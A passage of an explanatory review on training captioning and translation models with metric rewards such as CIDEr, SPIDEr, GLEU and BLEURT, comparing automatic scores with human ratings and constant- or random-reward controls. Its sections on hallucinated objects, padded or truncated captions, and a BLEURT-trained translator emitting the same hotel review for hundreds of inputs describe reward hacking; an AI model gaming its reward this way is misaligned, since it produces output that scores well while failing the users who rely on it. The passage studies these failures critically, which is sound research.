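Liu and colleagues therefore added the two metrics with equal weights and called the sum SPIDEr. They intended SPICE to keep the captions accurate and CIDEr to keep them fluent. They argued that SPIDEr meets the first criterion because both of its parts do, although the evidence for CIDEr in Anderson's test was weak. Despite the equal weights, CIDEr probably accounted for most of the variation in the reward, because CIDEr-D can reach 10 and SPICE only 1.

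They compared SPIDEr with several other rewards, including a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE-L, the standard metrics of the COCO captioning challenge. These are the scores from the challenge's test server, multiplied by 100:

| Reward | CIDEr-D | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 94.7 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 53.1 |
| BLEU-4 | 96.6 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 55.0 |
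| CIDEr | 99.5 | 33.3 | 24.9 | 54.8 |
| Sum of the standard metrics | 101.3 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 55.0 |
| SPIDEr | 100.0 | 32.2 | 25.1 | 54.4 |

Training on BLEU-4 gave the highest BLEU-4 score but did little to raise CIDEr-D. Training on CIDEr alone gave a lower CIDEr-D score than either combined reward. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but training on a metric alone is not necessarily the best way to raise it.

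The model trained on the sum of the standard metrics scored higher than the one trained on SPIDEr in every column and on the three shorter versions of BLEU. For 492 test images, Liu and colleagues then had three experienced raters judge each caption "bad", "okay", "good" or "excellent", and used the majority rating. Their main measure was the share of captions rated at least "okay", which they called "not bad". They chose it because they wanted above all to avoid embarrassing mistakes.

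The share was 38 percent for the model trained with maximum likelihood, and both reward-trained models did significantly better. The model trained on SPIDEr scored lower on every standard metric than the model trained on their sum, but its share in the human ratings was 4 percentage points higher. A sign test, which counts how often each model got the higher rating, gave a p-value of 0.014 for that difference.

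All the models' captions were still far below human ones. In a separate check of 505 human-written COCO references, raters judged 87 percent "not bad". Some of the remaining 13 percent had real errors, such as a truck "with pants in it's flat bed". Others seemed fine to Liu and colleagues but did not satisfy the raters.

The ratings are limited evidence about the rewards in two ways. Liu and colleagues dropped the model trained on SPICE alone before the study, so nobody measured how much people disliked its captions. They also attributed SPIDEr's success to its combination of fluency and accuracy, but their published rating instructions covered only content. A "bad" caption, for example, missed the main objects or contained obviously invented ones, so a caption that named everything correctly but ended in "with a" could have been rated "good".

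Even so, both reward-trained models in the study beat maximum likelihood, whereas Paulus and colleagues found that summaries trained on ROUGE alone were much less readable and less relevant than those from maximum likelihood. The metrics may have been safer for captions because a ten-word sentence leaves little room for padding, and because several references show more of what people consider worth mentioning than one does. The raters in the caption study were also judging content, so their ratings would not have reflected some readability problems of the kind Paulus and colleagues found.

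### Invented objects

A fluent caption can mention an object that is not in the picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), Anna Rohrbach and colleagues compared the objects in generated captions with those that people had labelled in each image or mentioned in its reference captions. They found that self-critical training often made these hallucinations more common, even as it raised the standard scores.

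The CIDEr formula may explain this. The rule $f > s/2$ applies to objects as well as fragments, with $f$ now the expected share of the added weight that will match. At typical similarities, a guess can raise the average reward even if it is probably wrong. A model captioning a picture of a desk may earn a higher average reward by mentioning a laptop if laptops are common enough in captions of desks. CIDEr has no separate penalty for false statements, so an invented laptop lowers the score by the same amount as a real one that the references don't mention.

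Liu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their raters counted captions with obviously invented objects as "bad", and reward-trained models produced fewer bad captions. In the printed examples, the maximum-likelihood model described a woman with an umbrella that none of the five references mentions, and it called a man's book a laptop computer. The models trained on SPIDEr and on the sum of the standard metrics made neither mistake. But the raters also marked captions down for missing the main subject, so a model could have earned better ratings by getting the subject right more often, even if it invented more minor details. Rohrbach and colleagues' result is better evidence on this question because they measured hallucination directly.

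### Fewer different captions

Maximum-likelihood training rewards a model for spreading its probability over all the ways people describe an image. Training on expected reward does not, so if one caption has the highest average score against the references, the best policy is to write that caption every time. CIDEr strengthens this tendency because it was designed to measure agreement with what most people would write.

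In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a street scene, four of the five reference captions mention a woman in a red coat or jacket. Two models trained on the sum of the standard metrics with the older MIXER algorithm wrote "a group of people walking down a street", and the model trained with rollouts wrote the same caption with "a city street" instead of "a street". The maximum-likelihood model did mention a woman, though it also described her as having the umbrella.

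Guo and colleagues measured novelty, the share of generated captions that do not appear word for word in the training data. Averaged over five runs, novelty was 59.3 percent for self-critical training and 77.8 percent with the four-word constraint. They did not report novelty for maximum likelihood, so the comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning had reduced it.

The figure for self-critical training may also be too high. A caption that breaks off after "with a" almost certainly does not appear in the training data, so it counts as new. If Guo and colleagues kept such captions, and if they made up 43.7 percent of the total, then only about 16 of the 59 percentage points came from complete captions, and nearly three quarters of the complete captions were exact copies of training captions.

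### Captions that stop too early

More recent captioning work has the opposite problem with the end token. People now want detailed descriptions, but models trained on short captions tend to stop after about a sentence. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) traces this to supervised training, which makes the end token too probable early on, and uses reinforcement learning on whole captions to gradually reduce this bias.

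REINFORCE can do this because the end token is one of the tokens it updates. If a short caption scores below the baseline, the update makes all its tokens less likely, including the end token. With a reward that favours detail, the model therefore learns to keep writing. The same mechanism produced the 30-word captions under SPICE, so a reward for longer descriptions also has to penalize useless additions.

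Newer algorithms do not remove that requirement. GRPO, which Liang applied to captioning in 2025, can slow the drift towards fragments or repetition because its KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. But if a caption ending in "with a" scores highest in its group, GRPO still makes that caption more likely.

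## Translation trained on BLEU and judged by people

Translation researchers tuned their systems directly on BLEU for over a decade before anyone trained a neural translator on it. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the usual method, MERT. It tuned only a few parameters, whereas reinforcement learning later adjusted every parameter of a neural network.

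### Tuning a few weights

The systems of that time were phrase-based. They learned a large table of phrases and their translations from existing translated texts, then built each new translation by joining phrases from the table. To choose among the possible results, they gave each candidate $y$ for a source sentence $x$ a weighted score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i w_i\, h_i(x, y)$$

Each feature $h_i$ measures one property of the candidate, such as how reliably its phrases translate each other, how probable it is under a language model, or how many words it has. Basic systems had around six features, according to lecture slides for the University of Washington's *CSE 517 Natural Language Processing Winter 2013*.

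Researchers built the phrase table from up to tens of millions of sentence pairs, and then tuned the weights $w_i$ on about a thousand separate sentences, as Neubig and Watanabe (2016) explain in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*. MERT does the tuning in three steps:

1. Translate the tuning sentences with the current weights and keep the best-scoring candidates for each.
2. Change the weights along a straight line and find the point where the winning candidates have the highest BLEU.
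3. Translate again with the new weights, add the new candidates to the old ones, and repeat until no new ones appear.

The search along the line is exact. Suppose only $\gamma$, the weight on the number of words, changes, and one sentence has three candidates:

| Candidate | Total score | Wins when |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | $-3 + 3\gamma$ | $\gamma < 0.67$ |
| the cat sat on the mat | $-5 + 6\gamma$ | $0.67 < \gamma < 2$ |
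| the cat sat on on the the mat mat | $-11 + 9\gamma$ | $\gamma > 2$ |

BLEU can change only at 0.67 and 2, where the model's top-ranked translation changes, so the program needs to try just one value in each range. A thousand sentences have many more such points, but the program can still compute BLEU for the whole set between each point and the next. So MERT needs neither a gradient nor a version of BLEU for single sentences.

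### Monsters

MERT works reliably for only a few dozen weights, so researchers developed other methods for larger models. One such method, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), takes pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusts the weights so that the one with the higher BLEU also gets the higher model score. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, used PRO to tune an Arabic–English system on the longer half of their tuning sentences. The system scored 44.6 BLEU on the test set, compared with 47.5 when tuned with MERT on the same sentences.

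The cause was a growing number of very long, worthless candidates, which they called monsters. By the third round, the worse candidate in each pair averaged 261 words, while the references averaged 53. For a sentence about strength in unity, one monster was mostly a string of function words. Another mentioned Pearl Harbor three times.

The better candidates in the first round happened to be slightly longer than the worse ones, so PRO learned to prefer length and overshot. PRO also selects the pairs with the largest difference in BLEU, so most pairs soon contrasted a reasonable translation with a monster. Such pairs don't teach the system to tell a good translation from a fairly good one. The monsters also remained in later rounds because PRO keeps the candidates from every round. Limiting the length difference within a pair to five words raised test BLEU to 48.1.

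The monsters came from a failure of the optimizer rather than metric gaming, since they correctly received low scores of about 2 out of 100. Metrics did distort phrase-based systems in milder ways. Tuning with MERT on METEOR, which favours recall, could produce overlong translations. Tuning with PRO on BLEU+1, a version of BLEU for single sentences that adds one to the n-gram counts, produced translations that were too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced part of this to the smoothing, which raises precision but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. A four-word output contains one four-word sequence, and if it doesn't match the reference, adding one raises the precision from 0 to 1/2. A 20-word output contains 17 such sequences, and if none match, the precision rises only to 1/18.

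Tuning had little room to exploit BLEU because it adjusted only a few weights, which set how much each feature counted. It could not invent phrases or learn that a certain fragment raises the score after a certain word. One of the features was also a language model that favoured fluent text. Bad weights could still produce gibberish, as the monsters show, but those weights also scored badly. People tended to prefer systems tuned on BLEU to systems tuned on TER, a metric that counts edits, although TER agreed well with human judgment when it was used only for evaluation.

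### GLEU and the mixed objective

Neural translation removed these limits, since training on a metric could now change the probability of any word in any context. Wu, Schuster and colleagues tested this on a large scale at Google in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They trained an English–French system on 36 million sentence pairs with maximum likelihood, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors, and then spent about three more days on reinforcement learning.

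Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, Wu and colleagues used a different reward, which they called GLEU. It pools all runs of one to four tokens and takes the lower of precision and recall. If $M$ of these n-grams match, and the output has $c$ of them and the reference $m$, then

$$\text{GLEU} = \min\Big(\frac{M}{c}, \frac{M}{m}\Big) = \frac{M}{\max(c, m)}$$

For the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the mat sat on the cat" matches 6 single words, 4 pairs and 1 run of three words, or 11 of 18 n-grams. Its GLEU score is 0.61, but its BLEU-4 score is zero because no run of four words matches. GLEU is no better than BLEU at measuring meaning, since the correct paraphrase "a feline lay upon the rug" scores only 0.06.

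GLEU discourages padding more than ROUGE does. Once an output has as many n-grams as the reference, adding text raises GLEU only if the share of new n-grams that match is higher than the current score. For a ROUGE F-score, the share only has to be higher than half the current score. Stopping early doesn't help either, because recall then falls below precision and GLEU uses the lower of the two.

For each source sentence, the program sampled 15 translations and used their average reward as the baseline. Wu and colleagues also kept some maximum-likelihood training to stabilize the process:

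$$O_{\text{mixed}} = 0.017\, O_{\text{ML}} + O_{\text{RL}}$$

The raw weight on the reward term is about 59 times the weight on the likelihood term, compared with 624 times in Paulus and colleagues' summarizer.

Reinforcement learning raised the average English–French BLEU score over eight training runs from 38.95 to 39.92. English–German BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it rose by about 0.4 on the development data, the sentences used to decide when to stop training.

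Changes to beam search could also produce part of the English–French gain without reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues had added two corrections, one to offset beam search's preference for short translations and one to penalize leaving parts of the source untranslated. On the development data, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with plain beam search, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 when both systems used the best settings for the corrections. Much of the gain with plain beam search apparently came from the system learning to translate the whole sentence at the right length.

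### What the raters saw

For the final comparison, Wu and colleagues combined the predictions of eight models into one system, both before and after reinforcement learning. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 ("completely nonsense translation") to 6 (perfect). They saw four translations of each sentence side by side.

| English–French translation | BLEU | Average rating |
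|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, maximum likelihood | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, followed by reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score by 0.81 points but did not narrow the gap to human translation. Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences may be too few to show a difference, the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

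Under either of the first two explanations, the study could have missed a real improvement. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 rating points. Wu and colleagues did not publish margins of error, but if the difference between a sentence's two ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error for the average difference would be roughly 0.09. The study would then probably have detected a gain of 0.14, but not one of 0.05.

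So sample size alone is not a convincing explanation, unless a BLEU point gained by training on BLEU-like scores improves quality less than one gained by building a better system. The ratings are consistent with this third explanation but do not prove it, since they cover only one language pair and the estimate rests on an assumed spread. They also show no sign of damage like that in the ROUGE-trained summaries.

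Because of this doubt, Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger translation data. Models trained on that data with maximum likelihood alone closed 58 to 87 percent of the gap in ratings between the old phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair.

### Smaller gains from BLEU

Training on BLEU seemed more rewarding in the first experiments. Ranzato and colleagues gained three points with a weak German–English system, and Shen and colleagues beat maximum likelihood with minimum risk training. Gains shrank as the starting systems improved. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, gained between 0.1 and 0.9 points on four language pairs with smoothed BLEU as the reward. They described this as consistent with the limited gains Sergey Edunov and colleagues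 reported in 2018.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, gained even less from training on BLEU. They had already used BLEU to pick the best version of each maximum-likelihood model. Further training on BLEU brought no improvement in two of six translation directions, and in the other four the score peaked within 200 steps.

BLEU also gives a training algorithm little information. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) write in *Beyond BLEU* that it "doesn't assign partial credit", so a near-synonym scores no higher than an unrelated word. Shu and colleagues point out that beam search tends to produce candidates that differ in only a few words. If none of those words match the reference, all the candidates get the same score and the system learns nothing from them.

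### BLEURT as the reward

Learned metrics seemed likely to provide a better signal than BLEU. One of them, BLEURT, takes a translation and a reference and outputs a number. Its developers started with BERT, a language network that Google had trained on large amounts of text. They trained it first to predict several automatic scores on artificial examples, then to predict the scores that people had given to real translations.

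Shu and colleagues wanted to know whether a translator trained on BLEURT would improve or would "hack" the metric with meaningless text. For each source sentence, they let the model produce ten candidates by beam search and compared the one with the highest BLEURT score, $y^+$, with the one with the lowest, $y^-$:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,[R(y^+) - R(y^-)] - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the BLEURT score, $s$ is the translation model's own score, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The loss is zero once the model scores the better candidate higher by a large enough margin. Computing the loss requires only two candidates in memory, which matters when both the translator and the metric are large networks.

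| BLEU score after training | German–English | Romanian–English | Russian–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 30.21 | 34.11 | 34.20 | 28.81 |
| Smoothed BLEU reward | 30.98 | 34.47 | 35.11 | 28.92 |
| BLEURT reward | 28.94 | 34.17 | 33.07 | 20.75 |

BLEURT scores rose by 11 to 80 percent, while BLEU fell for three of the four language pairs. For Japanese–English, BLEU fell by 8 points, a very large drop by the usual standards of translation research.

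Shu and colleagues had people judge the translations for the three language pairs where BLEU had fallen, and the raters did not see a collapse in quality. For each language pair, three people judged each of 50 translations from every pair of models. Most raters compared the translations with the reference, since few could read the source. For Japanese–English, the BLEURT-trained model won on adequacy (whether the meaning is right) in 26 percent of cases and lost in 29 percent. On fluency, it won in 24 percent and lost in 22 percent. Its translations differed from the original model's by about 12 tokens per sentence, so training had changed them a great deal without making them noticeably better or worse.

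Across all three pairs, the results against the maximum-likelihood model were:

| Reward | Adequacy, wins and losses | Fluency, wins and losses | Coverage, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 24% and 22% | 21% and 21% | 23% and 17% |
| Smoothed BLEU | 26% and 16% | 21% and 17% | 22% and 16% |

Coverage means how much of the source's content the translation keeps. Shu and colleagues called it the clearest benefit of BLEURT, and the BLEURT-trained model beat the original on coverage in all three language pairs. But with at most 150 sentences, a lead of 23 percent to 17 is about nine sentences, which could easily be chance. The model trained on smoothed BLEU had the same lead on coverage and a larger one on adequacy. The ratings show that BLEU scores can fall by more than a quarter without raters seeing a clear loss of quality, but not that BLEURT is a better reward than BLEU.

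Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores fell. They judged 25 better than the original model's, 10 about equal and 5 worse, and concluded that the model had not simply learned to exploit the metric.

### One translation for every sentence

Two years later, Yan and colleagues found a case where it had. They trained English–German systems with minimum risk training on several metrics and recorded how far each system's scores had changed when its reward peaked:

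| Reward | Change in the reward metric | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% |

COMET and UniTE, like BLEURT, are trained on human ratings. BERTScore compares a neural network's representations of individual words, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

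The system trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains the garbled word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). For another 386, it produced the same review with one letter capitalized differently. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." The review was a universal translation, meaning one that scores well whatever the source sentence is.

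Yan and colleagues gave two reasons why training could find the hotel review. The English–German training data contain many similar reviews, so the system could already produce such sentences easily. BLEURT also overrated them, perhaps because its own training data came partly from the same collections. When a sentence like the review appears among the candidates and scores higher than the actual translations, minimum risk training makes it more probable. Because it scores well against every reference, updates from unrelated source sentences also make it more probable.

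A German–English system trained on BARTScore often repeated "Mallorca!" because the metric rewards predictable text, and repeated words are easy to predict. Training on a version of BARTScore that measures recall produced universal suffixes, which are strings that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

The direction of translation helps explain why Shu and colleagues had not seen this collapse. All their systems translated into English, and Yan and colleagues found no collapse under BLEURT in that direction. In German–English training, the BLEURT score peaked after 100 steps, while in English–German training it kept rising for 5,750 steps, most likely because the system was learning to exploit the metric. The two teams also used different versions of BLEURT, so direction may not be the only cause.

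Two remedies worked. One mixed in maximum-likelihood training, with the reward term at 40 to 60 percent of the total weight. The other combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, so that a text had to score well on two metrics at once. Yan and colleagues checked the second remedy by measuring the entropy of the output, which shows how varied the translations are. With BLEURT alone, the entropy was 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. With either combination it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the references and the maximum possible for 3,003 sentences.

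### COMET as the reward

Training on COMET did not produce universal translations, but BLEU still fell by 15 percent. The translations may have been worse or merely worded differently, and the other metrics Yan and colleagues used to judge the systems cannot determine which. UniTE's score rose by 11 percent, but this is weak evidence that the translations improved because UniTE and COMET build on the same pretrained network. Yan and colleagues found that metrics with a common base tend to agree, and they warned that their method cannot detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

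Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, raised both BLEU and COMET scores. They used COMET-QE, a version of COMET that scores a translation against its source without a reference, to select a few hundred thousand good sentence pairs from millions. They trained a translation model on these pairs with maximum likelihood and then with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

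They also tried using the metrics only at the end, to choose among 100 finished translations. Choosing by COMET or COMET-QE raised those two scores more than reinforcement learning did, but other metrics improved little or got worse. Reinforcement learning improved scores more evenly across the metrics.

On one large dataset, selecting the data raised BLEU from 31.5 to 35.6 before any reinforcement learning. Training on BLEU then raised it to 36.3, and training on COMET raised it to 36.6. Ramos and colleagues took this as a sign that COMET is a better training signal than BLEU, even for raising BLEU. But COMET scores rose from 80.5 to almost the same level with either reward, 82.1 after training on BLEU and 82.2 after training on COMET. On a second dataset, the model trained on BLEU had the slightly higher COMET score, 86.8 against 86.7. Because such different rewards led to nearly the same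 scores, the choice between them cannot explain much of the gain.

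## Whether the reward caused the gains in translation

Training a translation system on BLEU usually raised its BLEU score a little, but the reward may not have been the reason, because reinforcement learning also gives the system extra training on its own output. A simple control is to repeat the training with a constant reward, so that good and bad translations score the same. Any gain that remains cannot have come from the metric.

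In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues ran this control on a German–English system. They trained it first with maximum likelihood and then with REINFORCE. They scored each sampled word by the average BLEU of 20 rollouts.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 30.31 |
| Followed by REINFORCE with a BLEU reward | 30.73 |
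| Followed by REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

Several other rewards gave between 30.73 and 30.84. The gain was small, but it recurred across runs and starting models.

### Peakiness

With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE amounts to maximum-likelihood training on the model's own outputs. Choshen and colleagues suspected that this helps by increasing peakiness, the concentration of probability on the few most likely tokens.

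Suppose a model has written "the cat sat on the" and gives "rug" a probability of 0.7, "mat" 0.2 and "bus" 0.1. It samples one of these tokens and gets a reward of 1 whichever it samples. The logit of the sampled token rises by 1 minus its probability, and the logit of each other token falls by that token's probability.

| Sampled token | Chance | Change in logits (rug, mat, bus) | New probability of "rug" |
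|---|---|---|---|
| rug | 0.7 | +0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.79 |
| mat | 0.2 | −0.7, +0.8, −0.1 | 0.39 |
| bus | 0.1 | −0.7, −0.2, +0.9 | 0.46 |

The changes in each logit average exactly zero when weighted by their probabilities. But the probability of "rug" rises in seven cases out of ten and falls by a larger amount in the other three. Any particular prefix appears only a few times in a translation system's training, so for most prefixes, training may only ever raise the probability of the token that was already most likely.

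In this example, the average probability of "rug" barely changes, dropping to 0.68, while the average entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Once the process has gone far, later updates seldom reverse it. If a token has a probability of 0.99, the model nearly always samples it, and its logit then rises by only 0.01.

Choshen and colleagues simulated single updates of this kind on token distributions from a real translation system with a vocabulary of about 30,700. One update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. Training the full translation system on BLEU lowered the average entropy from 3.45 to 2.82.

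### Why the right token rarely moves up

A second simulation tested whether REINFORCE can correct a model's mistakes when the reward is informative. The reward was 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten initially most likely tokens, and 0 for all others. The right token became the most likely within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number in real training.

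The average change in a token's logit shows what goes wrong. It is proportional to

$$p_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where $p_k$ is the token's probability, $r_k$ its reward and $\bar r$ the model's average reward. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.60 and earns 1, the right token has 0.02 and earns 2, and tokens that earn nothing have 0.10 between them. The average reward is then 0.92. The leading token's logit rises by $0.60 \times 0.08 = 0.048$ and the right token's by only $0.02 \times 1.08 = 0.022$. The right token has the better reward, but the model samples it so rarely that the leader pulls further ahead. By the time the average reward passes 1 and the leader starts to lose ground, the right token may almost never come up.

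In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right token was outside the top three about half the time. After training on BLEU, the right token ranked first more often and second less often, with little consistent change at lower ranks. Training on a constant reward produced a similar pattern.

Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning in translation mostly adjusts choices that were already nearly right, or helps for reasons unrelated to the reward. They also found that their system stopped learning when they subtracted a constant baseline to bring the average reward to zero. A baseline normally speeds up REINFORCE, so they took this as another sign that the reward had not caused the gains.

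### Lowering the temperature instead

The idea that a more peaked distribution can improve scores by itself came from work on text GANs, which are generators trained adversarially, with a second network's output as the reward. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) compared published GANs with an ordinary maximum-likelihood model sampled at lower temperatures. In one test, a fixed network stands in for the true source of the text, and the score measures how improbable the generated sentences are under that network, so lower is better.

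| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL, the best of the published GANs | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature near zero, the model generates the same sentence every time, and this test does not penalize the repetition. Caccia and colleagues therefore varied the temperature of every model and measured quality and variety together. The maximum-likelihood models produced better text than the GANs at any given level of variety.

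This supports the peakiness account less directly than it seems to. Lowering the temperature changes what a model writes when it samples, but not when it decodes greedily, because the tokens keep the same ranking by probability. Translation systems seldom sample their test output, so greater peakiness can raise their BLEU only if it also changes which token ranks first or how beam search ranks whole sentences. Choshen and colleagues did see the top-ranked token change under a constant reward, but they did not show why those changes favoured the right tokens.

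### A counterexample for minimum risk training

Minimum risk training weighs sampled outputs only against one another, and Choshen and colleagues proved with a three-output example that it does not maximize the expected reward. A single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5 sets all the probabilities:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

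The expected reward is

$$R(\theta) = \theta + 0.5\,(1 - \theta - 2\theta^2) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2$$

which peaks at $\theta = 0.25$. With two samples per update, minimum risk training instead settles near $\theta = 0.295$. Raising $\theta$ makes the good output a more likely, but it also makes the worthless output b more likely. When the two samples are a and c, the method registers only that a beats c. It ignores the cost of b, which is not in the sample, and so it overshoots.

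Here the method settles at a point where the expected reward is 0.5605, slightly below the peak of 0.5625. Choshen and colleagues note that other ways of defining the parameter could put the two points arbitrarily far apart. The proof removes the theoretical guarantee but does not show how well the method works in practice.

### New texts and negative rewards

Two years later Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the constant-reward control under a wider range of conditions. They thought Choshen and colleagues had neglected baselines and control over how widely the model explores, both standard parts of reinforcement learning.

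They used German–English translation again, with reinforcement learning on about 160,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks. In the in-domain case, the system had already learned from the same data by maximum likelihood. In the cross-domain case, it had learned from WMT15, a general collection of 3.9 million pairs, so the talks were new to it. During reinforcement learning the system never saw the reference translations, only the BLEU score of what it had written. These are the test results with a beam of five, averaged over three runs:

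| Training | In-domain BLEU | Cross-domain BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

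In the cross-domain case, the informative reward added 4.5 points with the best version of REINFORCE and 6.7 with minimum risk training. All three runs with the constant reward ended at exactly the starting score, apparently because no later version of the model did better than the original. A learning rate ten times lower gave an average gain of 0.09.

The constant reward made the model peakier than any other reward did, but peakiness alone made the model more confident in its mistakes. The average probability of the top token rose from about 0.45 to about 0.97, while the probability of the reference token fell by 0.12. With a BLEU reward and no baseline, the top token's probability rose to about 0.85 and the reference token's rose by 0.10.

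Rescaling the reward or subtracting its running average raised BLEU by one to two points in the cross-domain case. Either change makes some rewards negative, so an update can make a bad translation less likely. Minimum risk training does this too, but its lead over REINFORCE comes partly from scoring five translations per sentence instead of one.

The results for temperature are mixed. In-domain, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1 during training made the model less peaky and hardly changed BLEU (34.15 against 34.24). It also moved more reference tokens up from the lowest ranks, which is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never promote an unlikely token. Cross-domain, lower temperatures gave both peakier models and better translations, with BLEU scores of 23.82 at 0.8, 22.62 at 1 and 21.58 at 1.2. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to sample quality,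 since a model that is weak in the new domain produces mostly bad translations when sampled at a high temperature. These three scores alone would fit the peakiness explanation equally well.

### How far both studies can be right

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. When a system has already learned all it can from a set of references, training it on BLEU scores computed against the same references adds little. In-domain, Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained at most 0.6 points, and plain REINFORCE beat the constant reward by only 0.11. Choshen and colleagues worked under such conditions, so their experiment had little chance of showing an effect of the reward. Their warning holds for gains of a few tenths of a point on in-domain data, and much of the published work reports gains of this kind.

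The reward does cause the gains in at least some uses of reinforcement learning. One system gained nearly seven BLEU points from scores alone, so it must have used the information in them. It still fell short of maximum-likelihood training on the new references, which reached 29.38 BLEU, so the method is mainly useful where people can supply scores but not translations.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer could not reproduce the 0.4-point gain that the earlier study got from a constant reward, even in-domain. Subtracting a baseline from the reward stopped learning altogether in the earlier study but improved results in theirs. The studies used different systems, data and reward calculations, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

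The constant-reward control also does not work for self-critical training and similar methods, which take their baseline from the model's other outputs. With a constant reward, the baseline equals the reward, so subtracting it leaves zero and the model does not change. Testing whether the information in the reward matters under these algorithms requires a reward that varies but carries no information.

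### Random rewards for language models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran that test on language models that solve mathematics problems. Normally a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Shao and colleagues replaced this reward with several worse ones, including a coin toss, and trained with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accuracy on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark started at 49.4 percent and rose as follows:

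| Response earns a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Reward probabilities other than one half also worked, even one in a thousand. A probability of zero had no effect, because the reward was then constant.

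General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from most of the uninformative rewards, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models mostly performed the same or worse. Smaller models benefited less.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before this training, the model did so in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo2 models. The training had apparently strengthened an existing tendency that happened to help in this case.

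Shao and colleagues explained the gains from a coin-toss reward by pointing to clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. Because the limit is proportional to a token's current probability, likely tokens have more room to grow. At the usual setting of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping takes effect, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When they removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, although some runs still improved by chance. This explanation resembles the peakiness account, with clipping in place of a constant positive reward.

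### Disputes over the random-reward gains

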